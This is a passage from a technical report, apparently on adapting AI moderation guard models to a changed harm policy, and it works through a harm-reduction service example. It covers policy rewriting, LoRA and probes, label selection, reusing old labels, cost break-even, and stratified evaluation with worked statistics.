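Shieldstral has a different problem, which is that its false positives can add up across questions. ModerationBench asked it ten questions about each post, one per kind of violation, and flagged the post if any score exceeded 0.5. If each question wrongly flagged 4% of posts, independently of the others, the ten together would wrongly flag 34%. A few hundred labels could help set higher thresholds, although ModerationBench tested only the default of 0.5. The comparison with Mistral Small is also uneven, because that model has 24 billion parameters and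 Shieldstral has 3 billion.

### Labels as evidence for a better policy

A label can be more useful as the basis for a new sentence in the policy than as an example in the prompt. Suppose a reviewer finds that the guard allowed a dosage question from someone who had been drinking. Adding that question to the prompt as an example doesn't show whether the alcohol, the drug or the quantity made it unacceptable. A policy sentence forbidding dosage advice to people who have been drinking covers all 60 such questions in the traffic.

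According to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), even experienced teams struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. OpenAI therefore published policies for GPT-OSS-Safeguard that developers can adapt. The ModerationBench team worked out its own rules with a pilot of 100 posts. Two people labelled the posts separately, discussed every disagreement, and wrote down how to decide the edge cases before labelling the rest.

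Chakrabarti and colleagues used a language model to find unclear passages in the policies they were writing for CoPE. Their method, Binocular Labeling, compares two wordings of the same policy.

1. Write a policy.
2. Have a language model change as much of the wording as it can while keeping the meaning, then correct the result by hand.
3. Have an automated system label the same texts under each version.
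4. Set aside the texts that get the same label both times. Have people read the others and decide which label follows the original policy more faithfully.
5. Rewrite the policy where the disagreements show that it is unclear.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the F1 between the two sets of labels exceeds 0.9.

The F1 here treats one set of labels as the truth and the other as predictions. Suppose each version of the harm-reduction service's policy flags 300 of the 10,000 messages, and both flag 240 of the same messages. The F1 is 2 × 240 / (300 + 300), or 0.80, and reviewers have to read the 120 messages on which the versions disagree. If a rewrite raises the overlap to 275, the F1 rises to 0.92 and the disagreements fall to 50.

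An F1 above 0.9 shows that the labelling system is consistent, but its labels could still be wrong. If the system makes the same mistake with both versions, the labels match and nobody checks them. The service should therefore use some of its human labels on texts where both versions give the same result. If reviewers check 50 random dosage questions and find no mistakes, the error rate on dosage questions is probably below 6%.

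Testing revisions on a small set of labels can also give misleading results. Suppose a new version of the policy corrects eight of the guard's verdicts on 100 labelled messages and makes two correct ones wrong. If the new version were no better than the old one, at least eight of the ten changed verdicts would still be corrections about 5% of the time. After ten such revisions, there is about a 43% chance that at least one looks this good by luck. The service can set aside half of its labels during rewriting and test the final version on them once. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes a tool that instead adds to the test set by generating more cases around each failure while the user revises the prompt.

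Deployers can automate some of the rewriting. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) collects users' reports of wrong decisions and uses a language model to turn them into written rules, leaving the guard's weights unchanged. A rule that has been right *s* times and wrong *c* times gets a confidence equal to a low quantile of the Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution. At the 5% quantile, a rule with no failures has a confidence of 0.22 after one success and 0.76 after ten. Only rules above a chosen threshold go into the prompt, so a single complaint can't change the policy for everyone.

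Where similar cases have opposite labels, LiSA also writes narrower rules for each label. These rules produced most of the improvement in its tests, and the system still worked when 20% of the user reports were wrong. However, the tests simulated these reports from existing datasets about privacy and harmful AI agents, and real users may report some kinds of mistake but never notice others.

Even a clear policy may not correct a model's decisions. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on slurs that some members of the targeted groups use with pride. Supplying explicit definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. After rewriting a policy, a deployer should check the decisions themselves, because a model may give a better explanation for the same mistake.

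*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) asked 37 non-programmers to build moderation filters by labelling examples, writing rules or prompting a language model. Prompting performed best, but participants found all three methods hard to refine, and some ended up adding labelled examples to their prompts.

### A light update to the weights

If rewriting the policy barely changes the guard's verdicts, the labels may be more useful for training. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the number of weights that training has to change. It keeps each chosen weight matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

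*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. *B* starts at zero, so the guard initially behaves as before. The deployer can remove the added matrices to get the old guard back, or keep a separate pair for each policy. CoPE is a LoRA update to Google's Gemma 2 9B.

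LoRA can change the guard's features, but a probe can't. LoRA could therefore separate dosage questions from sales even if the final layer had merged them, as long as earlier layers still distinguish them. But updating 100 matrices of this size means training 6.5 million numbers, compared with a few thousand for a linear probe, and with only 200 labels the guard can easily memorise the messages. A probe is safer if the existing features are good enough. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) used probes on guards' activations to enforce a clause missing from the guards' training.

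*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarises a Google project that replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with 250 to 450 expert ones. Experts labelled items near the model's decision boundary in five or six rounds. A model with 3.25 billion parameters trained on these labels agreed with the experts 55% to 65% better than one trained on the crowdsourced labels.

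That comparison changed both who labelled the items and which items they labelled, so we can't tell how much careful selection contributed. The crowd may have applied a different definition than the experts did. The result is still encouraging for a deployer, because a few hundred labels that followed the right rule worked better than a huge number that followed it loosely. The guard that Sreedhar and colleagues trained on 500 examples also did well, but those examples included long written explanations.

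Narrow training can damage a model's other abilities. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *SafeVision* that an image guard trained on a single question-and-answer pair per image loses its ability to follow policies, so they wrote six varied pairs per image instead. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) argues that LoRA avoids the loss of reasoning ability that safety training can cause, although its evidence comes from models trained to refuse requests, not from guards.

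Training only on the service's current policy also doesn't teach the guard to use the policy text. That may be acceptable while the policy stays the same, but the next revision would require new labels and more training. If the policy changes often, it makes sense to fix the policy text first and train only on the mistakes that remain. Xu and colleagues alternate between the two steps. They train the guard with LoRA, have GPT-4o examine the guard's mistakes and add missing categories to the policy, then clean the data under the revised policy and train again.

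### Which messages to label

All three methods depend on finding messages that are harmful under one definition but not the other. In the running example, the old guard flags the 600 dosage questions and lets the 100 false cures through, so it matters a lot which messages the reviewers check.

| Messages the reviewers read | Disputed items, on average | False cures, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at random from all traffic | 14 | 2 |
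| 100 that the old guard flagged | 75 | 0 |
| 100 that it let through | 1 | 1 |

The random sample has a 13% chance of containing no false cures. Reviewers would need to read about 67 flagged messages to collect 50 dosage questions, but about 4,600 of the messages that the guard let through to collect 50 false cures.

Narrowing a definition of harm therefore takes fewer labels than widening it. When a deployer narrows the definition, the disputed items are all among those the old classifier flagged, whereas widening it means searching for them among everything the classifier didn't flag. User feedback has a similar bias, because someone whose dosage question gets blocked is likely to complain, but someone who believes in a false cure has no reason to report it.

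The service can read fewer messages to widen its definition of harm if it searches for violations. It could embed the policy's sentence about cures for addiction, retrieve the messages most similar to it, and use the false cures it finds as new queries. ModerationBench searched 40 million posts for the closest matches to known violations, and 34.6% of the results broke the policy, compared with 2.7% of random posts. At that rate, the service would find 50 false cures by reading about 145 messages. It may not do as well, because it has only 10,000 messages to search and starts with a sentence instead of known violations.

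Another approach is to run a general model with the new policy and label the messages on which it disagrees with the old guard. Suppose the general model is right 95% of the time on every kind of message. It will disagree with the old guard on 665 of the 700 disputed items and, through its own mistakes, on 465 of the other 9,300. Disputed items then make up 59% of the messages to review, compared with 7% of a random sample. The messages to review also include 95 of the 100 false cures.

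Active learning selects the items whose labels are likely to improve the classifier most, often those with scores near the threshold. This fails if the scores come from the old guard, because they measure uncertainty about the old definition. A dosage question with a score of 0.95 and a false cure with a score of 0.05 both look settled, so neither would be selected. The service should first train a probe on a few labels under the new policy, then select messages whose probe scores are near the threshold.

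Choosing only the most uncertain messages can also produce many near-copies of the same question. *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024) compared several selection methods and found that drawing from different clusters spread errors most evenly across categories. The gain was modest, with a standard deviation of 29.7 compared with 33.2 to 33.8 for the other methods. Selection is harder when violations are very rare. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) at Google study ads that become offensive only beside a particular search query, and list scarce examples and the high cost of human labelling among the main challenges.

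### The bias in a selected sample

A sample chosen this way no longer resembles the traffic. If reviewers label 100 flagged messages and 100 unflagged ones, they will find that the old guard was wrong about 76 of the 200, or 38%, but its true error rate on the traffic under the new definition is 7%.

Weights can correct this when every message had a known chance of selection. There are 800 flagged messages, so each of the 100 labelled ones counts as 8, while each labelled message from the unflagged group counts as 92. The estimated number of errors is 75 × 8 + 1 × 92 = 692, close to the true figure of 700. But the weight of 92 makes the estimate unstable. If the sample contains no false cures, which happens about a third of the time, the estimate drops to 600, and with two it rises to 784.

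The same bias affects a classifier trained on the sample. Violations make up 25% of the flagged messages but 3% of the traffic, so a probe trained only on flagged messages would score messages too high. Examples in a prompt may have a similar effect. About 90% of the examples in ModerationBench's prompts were violations.

Weighting cannot correct for messages that the search had no chance of finding. If the service searches for "cure for addiction", it may miss a post that promises to "reset your brain in three days". The probe would then learn from the obvious advertisements, and a test drawn from the same search would make it look accurate. The service can vary its queries, but it also needs to label a random sample of the messages that neither the guard nor the search picked out. If a sample of 100 contains no violations, the rate among the rest is probably below 3%. There could still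 be up to 270 violations in 9,000 messages, nearly three times the number of false cures in the example.

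## When is it worth relabelling the training data?

A typical guard is trained on tens of thousands of labels, far more than the few hundred new ones, and most of the old labels are still correct under the new definition. In the running example, the two definitions agree on 93% of messages. A deployer with the training data can therefore try to reuse it, and one with only the guard's weights can start from a public dataset such as WildGuardMix.

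### What an old label is still worth

The simplest way to reuse old data is to train on both sets with different weights. The developer picks a number *α* between 0 and 1 and minimises

combined error = *α* × (error on the new labels) + (1 − *α*) × (error on the old labels)

Suppose the old set has 60,000 messages in the same proportions as the harm-reduction service's traffic, and the service labels 500 more at random. The old set contains 3,600 dosage questions labelled "unsafe", and the new set about 30 labelled "safe". If every label counts equally, the ideal score for a dosage question is 3,600/3,630, or 99%. To bring it below 50%, the developer must make each old label count for less than 1/120 of a new one. At that weight, the 55,800 old labels that are still right count for less than 465 new ones. With ten times as much old data, each old label would need a tenth of the weight, so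 the extra data would add nothing.

Old labels are worth far more if the definitions never clash outright. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, studied this case. Let *p*_old and *p*_new be the probabilities that a message counts as harmful under each definition. They assume that both lie on the same side of ½ for every message, and that

|*p*_old − ½| ≥ *C* |*p*_new − ½|^*γ*

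The exponent *γ* measures how weak the signal in the old labels may be. If *C* = 1 and reviewers would call a message harmful 70% of the time under the new definition, the old labellers must have called it harmful at least 95% of the time when *γ* = 0.5, 70% when *γ* = 1, and 54% when *γ* = 2.

Under these conditions, the error of the best possible method shrinks as if the developer had this many new labels:

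*n*_old^((2*β* + *d*)/(2*γβ* + *d*)) + *n*_new

Here *d* is the number of features, and *β* describes how smoothly the probability of harm changes between similar messages. With *d* = 10, *β* = 1 and *γ* = 1, 60,000 old labels are worth 60,000 new ones. They are worth about 12,500 new labels if *γ* = 2 and 163,000 if *γ* = 0.5, because clear labels are more informative than ambiguous ones. These figures ignore constants, so they are only rough.

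The assumption that both definitions give the same best verdict is reasonable when crowd workers and experts apply one rule with different care. It fails for dosage questions and false cures, where the definitions give different verdicts. Cai and Wei also give a method that sets its weights from the data, using a message's nearest neighbours in both the old and new sets. Where the labels in the two sets conflict, the method follows the set with stronger evidence, so hundreds of unanimous old labels would override a handful of unanimous new ones.

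Fan, Gao and Klusowski (2023), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Unreliable Source Data*, drop the assumption. For a linear classifier with normally distributed features, they show that the lowest achievable extra error is roughly the smaller of

*k* log *d* / *n*_old + Δ²  and  *k* log *d* / *n*_new

where *k* is the number of features that matter and Δ is the angle, in radians, between the old and new rules' weights. With 20 relevant features out of 4,096, 60,000 old labels and an angle of 0.3 (17 degrees), the old data give 0.003 + 0.09, or about 0.093. That beats the 0.33 from 500 new labels alone. By about 1,800 new labels, the old data have lost their advantage, and collecting more of them would reduce only the 0.003.

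The paper's rule for combining the two sets is to train a classifier on the new labels, use its result wherever its score is far enough from 50%, and use the old classifier for the rest. The service could do this with a probe and its existing guard. If the probe gave a dosage question a score of 0.1, the service would let it through even if the guard rated it almost certainly unsafe. The rule helps less with false cures, because 500 random messages contain only about five of them.

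### Drop, relabel or replace

Using one weight for the whole old set gives its right and wrong labels the same weight. A developer who can find the disputed items has better options.

| Treatment of the 60,000 old items | Labels to produce | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the 4,200 disputed items | None | The guard has to guess about whole types of message |
| Relabel only the disputed items | 4,200, plus false leads from the search | The search misses unusual wording |
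| Relabel everything | 60,000 | The labeller spoils labels that were right |
| Generate a new set from the policy | As many as needed | The examples don't resemble real messages |

Dropping the disputed items leaves the guard with no dosage questions to learn from. It might then label these questions "unsafe" because they resemble the 1,200 sales posts, which also name drugs and quantities and are still labelled "unsafe". Dropping works better when combined with a few hundred new labels. No old labels then contradict the 30 dosage questions labelled "safe", and the 55,800 correct old labels can keep their full weight.

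Relabelling the disputed items requires finding them first. After a policy change, Lu and colleagues search their case library by keyword and by similarity to a few sample posts. The change in their experiment added four exemptions, including one for factual discussion of a single person that doesn't generalise to a whole gender. A fine-tuned model's average precision then fell from 77% to 65%, even though its training included policy text.

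The search doesn't have to find every mislabelled item, as long as the ones it misses are scattered. If it finds 90% of the dosage questions, the 360 that remain mislabelled raise the average target for the type to only 10%, far below the usual threshold. But if those 360 are all written in slang, the guard can learn that dosage questions in slang are unsafe.

Relabelling everything can also correct old mistakes. *Protect* (2025), a set of guards for businesses, used a larger model to relabel its training data. The new labels differed from the originals in about 21% of cases, and most of the corrections were to false positives. But the gain depends on the labeller's accuracy. In the example, 4,200 of the 60,000 labels are wrong under the new definition. A labeller that is right 95% of the time would leave 3,000 wrong labels, and one that is right 93% of the time would leave 4,200, the same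 as before. If the 95% labeller relabelled only the disputed items, it would leave 210.

A deployer can spend the labelling budget on old messages or new ones. *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2022) compared the two options for images, assuming that both cost the same. Labelling new images was better because the old ones still contributed their old labels. One test used 50,000 images labelled with broad groups of species and 50,000 labelled with exact species. A model trained first on the broad groups and then on the exact species was right 73.6% of the time. Training on both sets together raised this to 83.0%, and also using the broad labels to rule out impossible species raised it to 84.3%. Relabelling every old image would have given 84.5%.

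The result doesn't transfer directly to a new definition of harm, because the change can make old labels false. A "bird" label stays true when the new list divides birds into species, but "unsafe" is false for a dosage question under the service's policy. The service can avoid this problem by training a classifier to predict the type of message instead of the verdict. An old "unsafe" label then means "dosage question or sale", which is still true, and an old "safe" label means "false cure or something else". A short list converts types into verdicts, and the next policy change may only require editing that list.

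Generating examples from the policy text is most useful for rare violations. The service sees 100 false cures in 10,000 messages, but a language model can write thousands. Roblox's guard improved greatly when its developers generated training examples from the company's policy. Anthropic's researchers also train guards on synthetic data, generated from a written "constitution" of rules about weapons of mass destruction. The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) flagged only 0.05% of exchanges on real traffic. Synthetic training can therefore produce a guard with few false alarms, at least when the forbidden topic is far from ordinary conversation. Dosage questions and sales posts are much more alike, so the service would need real messages to check the result.

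If a revision only adds rules, the developer may not have to retrain on everything. *BabelSafe* (2026) simulated an update by holding back a tenth of its rules, then training on them together with about five examples of each earlier rule. The old examples help the guard retain rules that still apply, so a developer who reverses a rule has to leave out or relabel any examples that contradict the new version.

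### How a labeller's errors reach the guard

People can't label 60,000 messages cheaply, so developers usually give the policy to a language model and train on its verdicts. Random mistakes do limited damage. If the labeller marks a share *a* of harmless messages as harmful and misses a share *b* of harmful ones, the guard's ideal score becomes

*s* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) *p*

where *p* is the correct probability of harm. As long as *a* + *b* is below 1, the ranking survives. With *a* = 10% and *b* = 30%, a message that should score 0.5 scores 0.4, and lowering the threshold to 0.4 corrects for the labeller's errors.

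The formula assumes equal error rates on all kinds of message, which is rarely true of a language model. If the policy forbids dosage advice to people who have been drinking and the labeller misses that exception, it will mark their dosage questions as safe. The guard will learn to do the same, and adjusting its threshold will not correct the error.

Sandoval and Topcu provide evidence of how closely a guard comes to match its labeller. They had GPT-5-Nano label exchanges under a written policy, then trained probes to predict where a guard would disagree with its labels. They reversed the guard's verdict where disagreement was likely and compared the results with human labels that the probes had never used.

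| Data and guard | Agreement with people before | After | GPT-5-Nano's own agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 81.3% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 3 | 89.2% | 92.2% | 92.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 91.7% | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 90.3% | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3 | 95.0% | 94.6% | 93.0% |
| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 98.7% | 95.7% | 93.0% |

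Guards improved if they had agreed with people much less often than GPT-5-Nano did, and the two that had clearly agreed more often got worse. WildGuard's starting figure is inflated because its developers trained it on WildGuardMix. The human annotators may also have followed a somewhat different rule, in which case part of the fall reflects a change of definition and not an error. Either way, training moves the guard towards the labeller's reading of the policy, so a deployer should check that reading before training on the labels.

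Using a jury of several models removes some mistakes, but not the ones the models share, and models often misread the same sentence in the same way. People should therefore check some labels of every type, including some for each exception in the policy.

### What 60,000 labels did for Iris

Reflection's Iris, released in November 2026, is an example of a large relabelling effort. Ovalle and colleagues drew its 60,361 labelled records from public datasets, generated examples and human-written text. A jury of language models labelled the records and disagreed with the human majority on roughly one label in seven.

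Safe records counted as negative in all 14 categories. A harmful record counted as positive in the categories it violated and negative in at most one unrelated category, and the loss excluded the other categories. This prevents a fraud example from teaching the guard that the text contains no other illegal activity when nobody checked for it. A deployer could use the same technique to drop a disputed label in one category while keeping the item's other labels.

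The team also trained three copies of a larger teacher model on an earlier set of 46,839 labelled records. It averaged their probabilities on another 106,978 records and used the averages as training targets for Iris, the smaller model. A target of 0.6 marks a message as borderline, which a yes-or-no label can't do.

Iris began as a 32-layer language model. The team compared probes on each layer at false-positive rates of up to 10%. Layer 18 separated violations better than the last layer did, so the team kept only the first 18 layers. It also removed half of the model's "experts", parts that run only for some tokens. The resulting guard has 28.7 billion parameters but uses 3.2 billion per token.

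The team compared Iris with seven other models on its own test of 3,195 requests and 4,338 responses. The table shows five of them, with compute per item in TFLOP (trillions of operations).

| Model | F1, requests | F1, responses | Requests caught at 5% | Responses caught at 5% | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.888 | 0.890 | 78.6% | 93.2% | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.885 | 0.803 | 46.6% | 31.0% | 52.5 |
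| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.877 | 0.813 | 51.2% | 48.3% | 98.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.861 | 0.786 | 66.1% | 39.5% | 140.3 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 0.765 | 0.679 | 66.1% | 35.4% | 29.9 |
| Shieldstral | 0.735 | 0.710 | 40.4% | 65.7% | 19.9 |

The "caught at 5%" columns give the share of violations each model catches when it may flag at most 5% of safe items. DeepSeek nearly equals Iris on request F1 but is far behind on this measure. By default, it catches 1,291 of the 1,479 harmful requests and wrongly flags 148 safe ones. The limit allows only 85 false alarms, so the threshold has to rise enough to remove at least 63. A model that reasons before giving a verdict usually assigns it a probability close to 0 or 1, so the false alarms and many real violations have almost the same score. Raising the threshold therefore also made DeepSeek miss 602 violations it had caught before.

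The gap depends on what share of safe requests each model may flag. If the limit is 10%, DeepSeek catches 87.3% of the harmful requests and Iris catches 88.6%. The gap also depends on reasoning effort. The headline comparison is with Qwen3.8-27B at its highest effort, which catches 66.1%, but the same model catches 70.6% at low effort. GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B, by contrast, drops from 66.1% to 40.6% with less reasoning.

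Reflection has an interest in these results, because it wrote the policy, built the guard and made the test. The test responses were labelled by a panel of three language models, none of which had labelled the training data. Iris was trained on the policy with tens of thousands of examples, whereas most of the guards it was compared with were only given the policy in a prompt. The comparison is useful for choosing between training and prompting, but it doesn't show that Iris would suit another organisation's policy. Iris's category for illegal activities includes help with controlled substances, so the harm-reduction service might have to relabel data for Iris too.

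Results on public benchmarks are less one-sided. The team scored the models once on every item and once without the 16% of items whose labels both DeepSeek and GLM had rejected under Reflection's policy. Nearly nine in ten of the rejected labels were "harmful", so Reflection's policy seems to define harm more narrowly than the benchmarks do.

| Average F1 | Requests, all | Requests, filtered | Responses, all | Responses, filtered |
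|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.816 | 0.941 | 0.820 | 0.933 |
| Shieldstral | 0.819 | 0.874 | 0.853 | 0.904 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.770 | 0.940 | 0.778 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.767 | 0.935 | 0.781 | 0.934 |

Shieldstral leads on the original labels, but Iris overtakes it after filtering. The filter favours DeepSeek, which was used to help choose the items, but Qwen was not used for filtering and scores almost as well. On these easier tests, a strong general model given the policy does about as well as a guard trained on it, so the main advantage of training is a lower cost per item.

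### The break-even point

A deployer can estimate when that saving pays for relabelling:

break-even number of items = cost of relabelling and retraining / (cost per item with the policy in the prompt − cost per item without it)

The figures below rest on these assumptions:

- Compute costs $5 per million TFLOP, about the price of a GPU that rents for $2.50 an hour and averages 140 TFLOP a second.
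- Three models of Qwen3.8-27B's size label 60,000 items, and the deployer trains a guard of Iris's size. Together this takes about $150 of compute.
- People check 2,000 labels at $1 each, and an engineer spends 80 hours on the project at $100 an hour.

One relabelling then costs $10,150, nearly all of it for people's time. The compute figure in the Iris comparison holds only if the server processes the policy once and reuses the result for every item. Without reuse, a 4,000-token policy adds about 2 × (active parameters) × 4,000 operations per item.

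| Guard that reads the policy | Extra cost per million items | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B, policy reused | $101 | 101 million items |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B, policy reread each time | $245 | 42 million items |
| Qwen3.8-27B, policy reused | $653 | 16 million items |
| Qwen3.8-27B, policy reread each time | $1,677 | 6 million items |

If the harm-reduction service handles 10,000 messages a day, it would take more than four years to reach 16 million, and any policy change in that time would restart the count. A platform with 10 million messages a day would recover the cost in under two days if the alternative were Qwen, or in ten days if it were GPT-OSS-Safeguard. It could retrain after every monthly policy revision and still save money.

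Commercial prices change the result for small services. In the Bluesky experiment, running Gemini with the full policy cost about one cent per post, including images. At that price, the break-even point is about a million items, or 100 days of the service's traffic. But a guard that must respond immediately needs a GPU running all day, which costs $60, even if it processes items for only 12 minutes. The service would then save about $40 a day and take eight months to break even.

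Accuracy can matter more than compute. If a trained guard's false positive rate were one percentage point lower than GPT-OSS-Safeguard's, reviewers would have 97 fewer safe messages to read each day. At $1 per message, that alone would cover the cost of relabelling in about 15 weeks. Such a gain is plausible, since OpenAI itself says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform GPT-OSS-Safeguard, but a service that can't afford that many good labels shouldn't count on it.

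Smaller repairs than relabelling the training data may be enough. Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 changes in traffic and refitted their probes after each one, labelling 300 messages at a time. This restored the required performance in 79 of the 100 cases, with a median of 600 labels. When they fine-tuned the guard on one of the harder cases, recall rose by about six points, but on a larger test, refitted probes also met the standard without fine-tuning. The simulations changed the traffic but not the policy, so adapting to a reversed rule could be harder.

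A deployer can also combine a guard that uses little compute with one that uses more. Cunningham and colleagues screened all traffic with a small classifier and sent about 10% of it to a larger one. This setup cut computation by a factor of 5.4, although a threefold reduction came from using a more efficient large classifier. The harm-reduction service could keep its old guard as the screen and have Qwen, with the new policy in its prompt, review the 8% of messages that the guard flags. If the screen used as little compute as Iris, this would take about 21 TFLOP per message instead of 140, and Qwen could release the dosage questions without any relabelling. The false cures would still get through, because the old guard never flags them. To catch them, the service would need a second screen, such as a probe trained on a few hundred real and generated examples.

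## How can a deployer check that the classifier follows the new policy?

A deployer can't tell from public benchmark scores whether retargeting worked, because the benchmarks' labels follow other definitions of harm. A guard that follows the new policy can even score lower than one that doesn't. Suppose the harm-reduction service ends up with a guard that follows its new policy perfectly, flagging the 200 sales posts, the 100 false cures and nothing else. On a benchmark with the old labels, this guard has a precision of 67%, a recall of 25% and an F1 of 0.36, while the guard that the service started with would have an F1 of 1.

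A deployer needs to test on its own messages as well as its own definition of harm, because relabelling a benchmark helps only in part. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 32,460 items from nine public datasets under a single list of 15 harm categories. Three language models labelled each item, and people decided the 12,327 cases where the models didn't fully agree. Llama Guard 3 8B was right on 70% of test items as released and on 88% after fine-tuning on the new labels. The fine-tuned guard's F1 was 0.90 on the datasets used in training, but 0.66 on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, two relabelled datasets that were left out of training. Qwen3Guard 8B's F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.37. Violations are probably rarer in the two held-out datasets, which would lower any guard's F1, but that doesn't explain why Qwen3Guard's score fell more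 than twice as far as Llama Guard's.

The test score also depends on the mix of messages. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Shieldstral's F1 was 0.13 on random Bluesky posts and 0.91 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated. Flagging every post in the second set would also have scored 0.91.

### A test set in three parts

The service can build its test set from three sources.

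| Part | Contents | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | 300 messages | Prevalence and the false-positive rate |
| Disputed items | 100 dosage questions and 100 false cures | Whether the guard has adopted the new definition |
| Undisputed harms | 100 sales posts | Whether retargeting damaged what already worked |

The service should keep the results separate, because an average can hide a complete failure on one kind of item. A guard that flags only the sales posts is right on 99% of random traffic. On the disputed items, it gets every dosage question right but every false cure wrong. If the guard takes the policy as input, the service can also run the disputed items under the old policy and check that the verdicts change, as Song and colleagues do with their Policy Shift Score.

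Undisputed harms need their own sample because training on new harms can weaken a guard on old ones. When Mo and colleagues fine-tuned guards on five groups of harms in turn, the guards retained less of their earlier performance than a system with a separate model for each group. The service can run the old and retargeted guards on the same 100 sales posts and count those that only the old guard catches. If there are none, the retargeted guard probably misses fewer than 3% of sales posts that the old guard would catch.

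If a policy covers several harms, the deployer also needs a separate result for each one. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports that, on tests built from Instagram's rules, guard models averaged an F1 of 0.72 for hate speech and 0.27 for identity misrepresentation.

### Nine violations are too few

Of 300 random messages, about 291 are safe under the new policy. If the guard flags 15 of these, its false-positive rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 8%. That is precise enough to be useful. Recall is much harder to measure, because the sample contains only about nine violations. Suppose the guard catches eight of them. The usual formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 68% to 109%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval works better for small samples:

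interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 8/9, *n* = 9 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 57% to 98%, so the guard might miss anywhere from two in five violations to almost none. To measure recall to within five points, the service would need about 150 violations, which would mean labeling about 5,000 random messages.

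Stratified sampling makes better use of the labels. It samples and labels each group of messages separately, then weights the results by group size. Suppose the retargeted guard flags 500 of the 10,000 messages, and a general model with the policy in its prompt flags 500 of the rest. The service divides its 300 labels as follows.

| Group | Messages | Labelled | Violations found | Estimated total |
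|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guard flags them | 500 | 30 | 16 | 267 |
| Only the general model flags them | 500 | 110 | 7 | 32 |
| Neither flags them | 9,000 | 160 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 267/(267 + 32), or 89%. Its uncertainty comes from adding the groups' variances, each multiplied by the square of the group's share of the traffic, as *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) shows for accuracy. Recall is much more sensitive to errors in the number of missed violations than to errors in the number caught, so the flagged group gets only 30 labels. If the last group really contains no violations, the 95% interval is about 82% to 97%. Random sampling would need roughly 2,100 labels to get an interval this narrow.

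That condition strongly affects the recall estimate. Finding no violations in 160 messages is consistent with a rate of up to about 2%, or 169 violations among the 9,000. With the other two estimates unchanged, recall would then be 57%, no better than the lower limit from random sampling. If the service labelled 1,000 messages from this group and still found none, the upper limit would fall to about 27 violations, which would put recall at 82%. The service can collect these labels over several months, or use further screens to make the unflagged group smaller.

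A poor screening model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people decide the labels. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes this point and proposes this kind of sampling for platforms' reports under EU law. The gain from stratified sampling can be large where violations are less rare. In a simulation with 600 labels, *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) found that it cut the spread of estimated recall from 0.034 to 0.014.

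### Why tuning labels can't also be test labels

Suppose the service uses the nine violations in its random sample to choose a threshold. It sets the threshold at the second-lowest of their scores, so the guard catches eight of the nine. The measured recall of 89% is too high an estimate for new violations, because the service measured it on the same violations it used to choose the threshold. A new violation's score is equally likely to fall into any of the ten intervals separated by the nine scores, and two of those intervals lie below the threshold. The expected recall on new violations is therefore 80%.

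Choosing the best of several prompts inflates the score in the same way. Once the service has looked at an item while revising the policy, that item therefore belongs in the tuning set.

### The ceiling set by human agreement

Suppose two careful readers of the policy agree on 90% of items. A classifier that gets all of those right can score higher only by matching the labels of whichever reader labeled the test set on the disputed items. Those same verdicts would be wrong under the other reader's labels. A score above 90% therefore doesn't show that the classifier follows the policy any better than one that scores 90%.

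When violations are rare, a high agreement rate is falsely reassuring. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, two annotators independently labelled 1,000 random posts and agreed on 96.9% of them, disagreeing on 31. But only 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the policy. Even if both annotators had flagged all 27, the F1 between them would be 2 × 27 / (2 × 27 + 31), or 0.64, and the best model in the study scored 0.60.

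Discussion settled 21 of the 31 disagreements, and a third person decided the other ten. Counting only those ten raises the ceiling to about 0.84. Deployers should use this figure because discussion and clearer instructions can settle many first-round disagreements. Other disagreements reflect differences in values, which *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found even among language models acting as annotators. If reviewers disagree about whether detailed dosage advice is responsible, the deployer has to decide.

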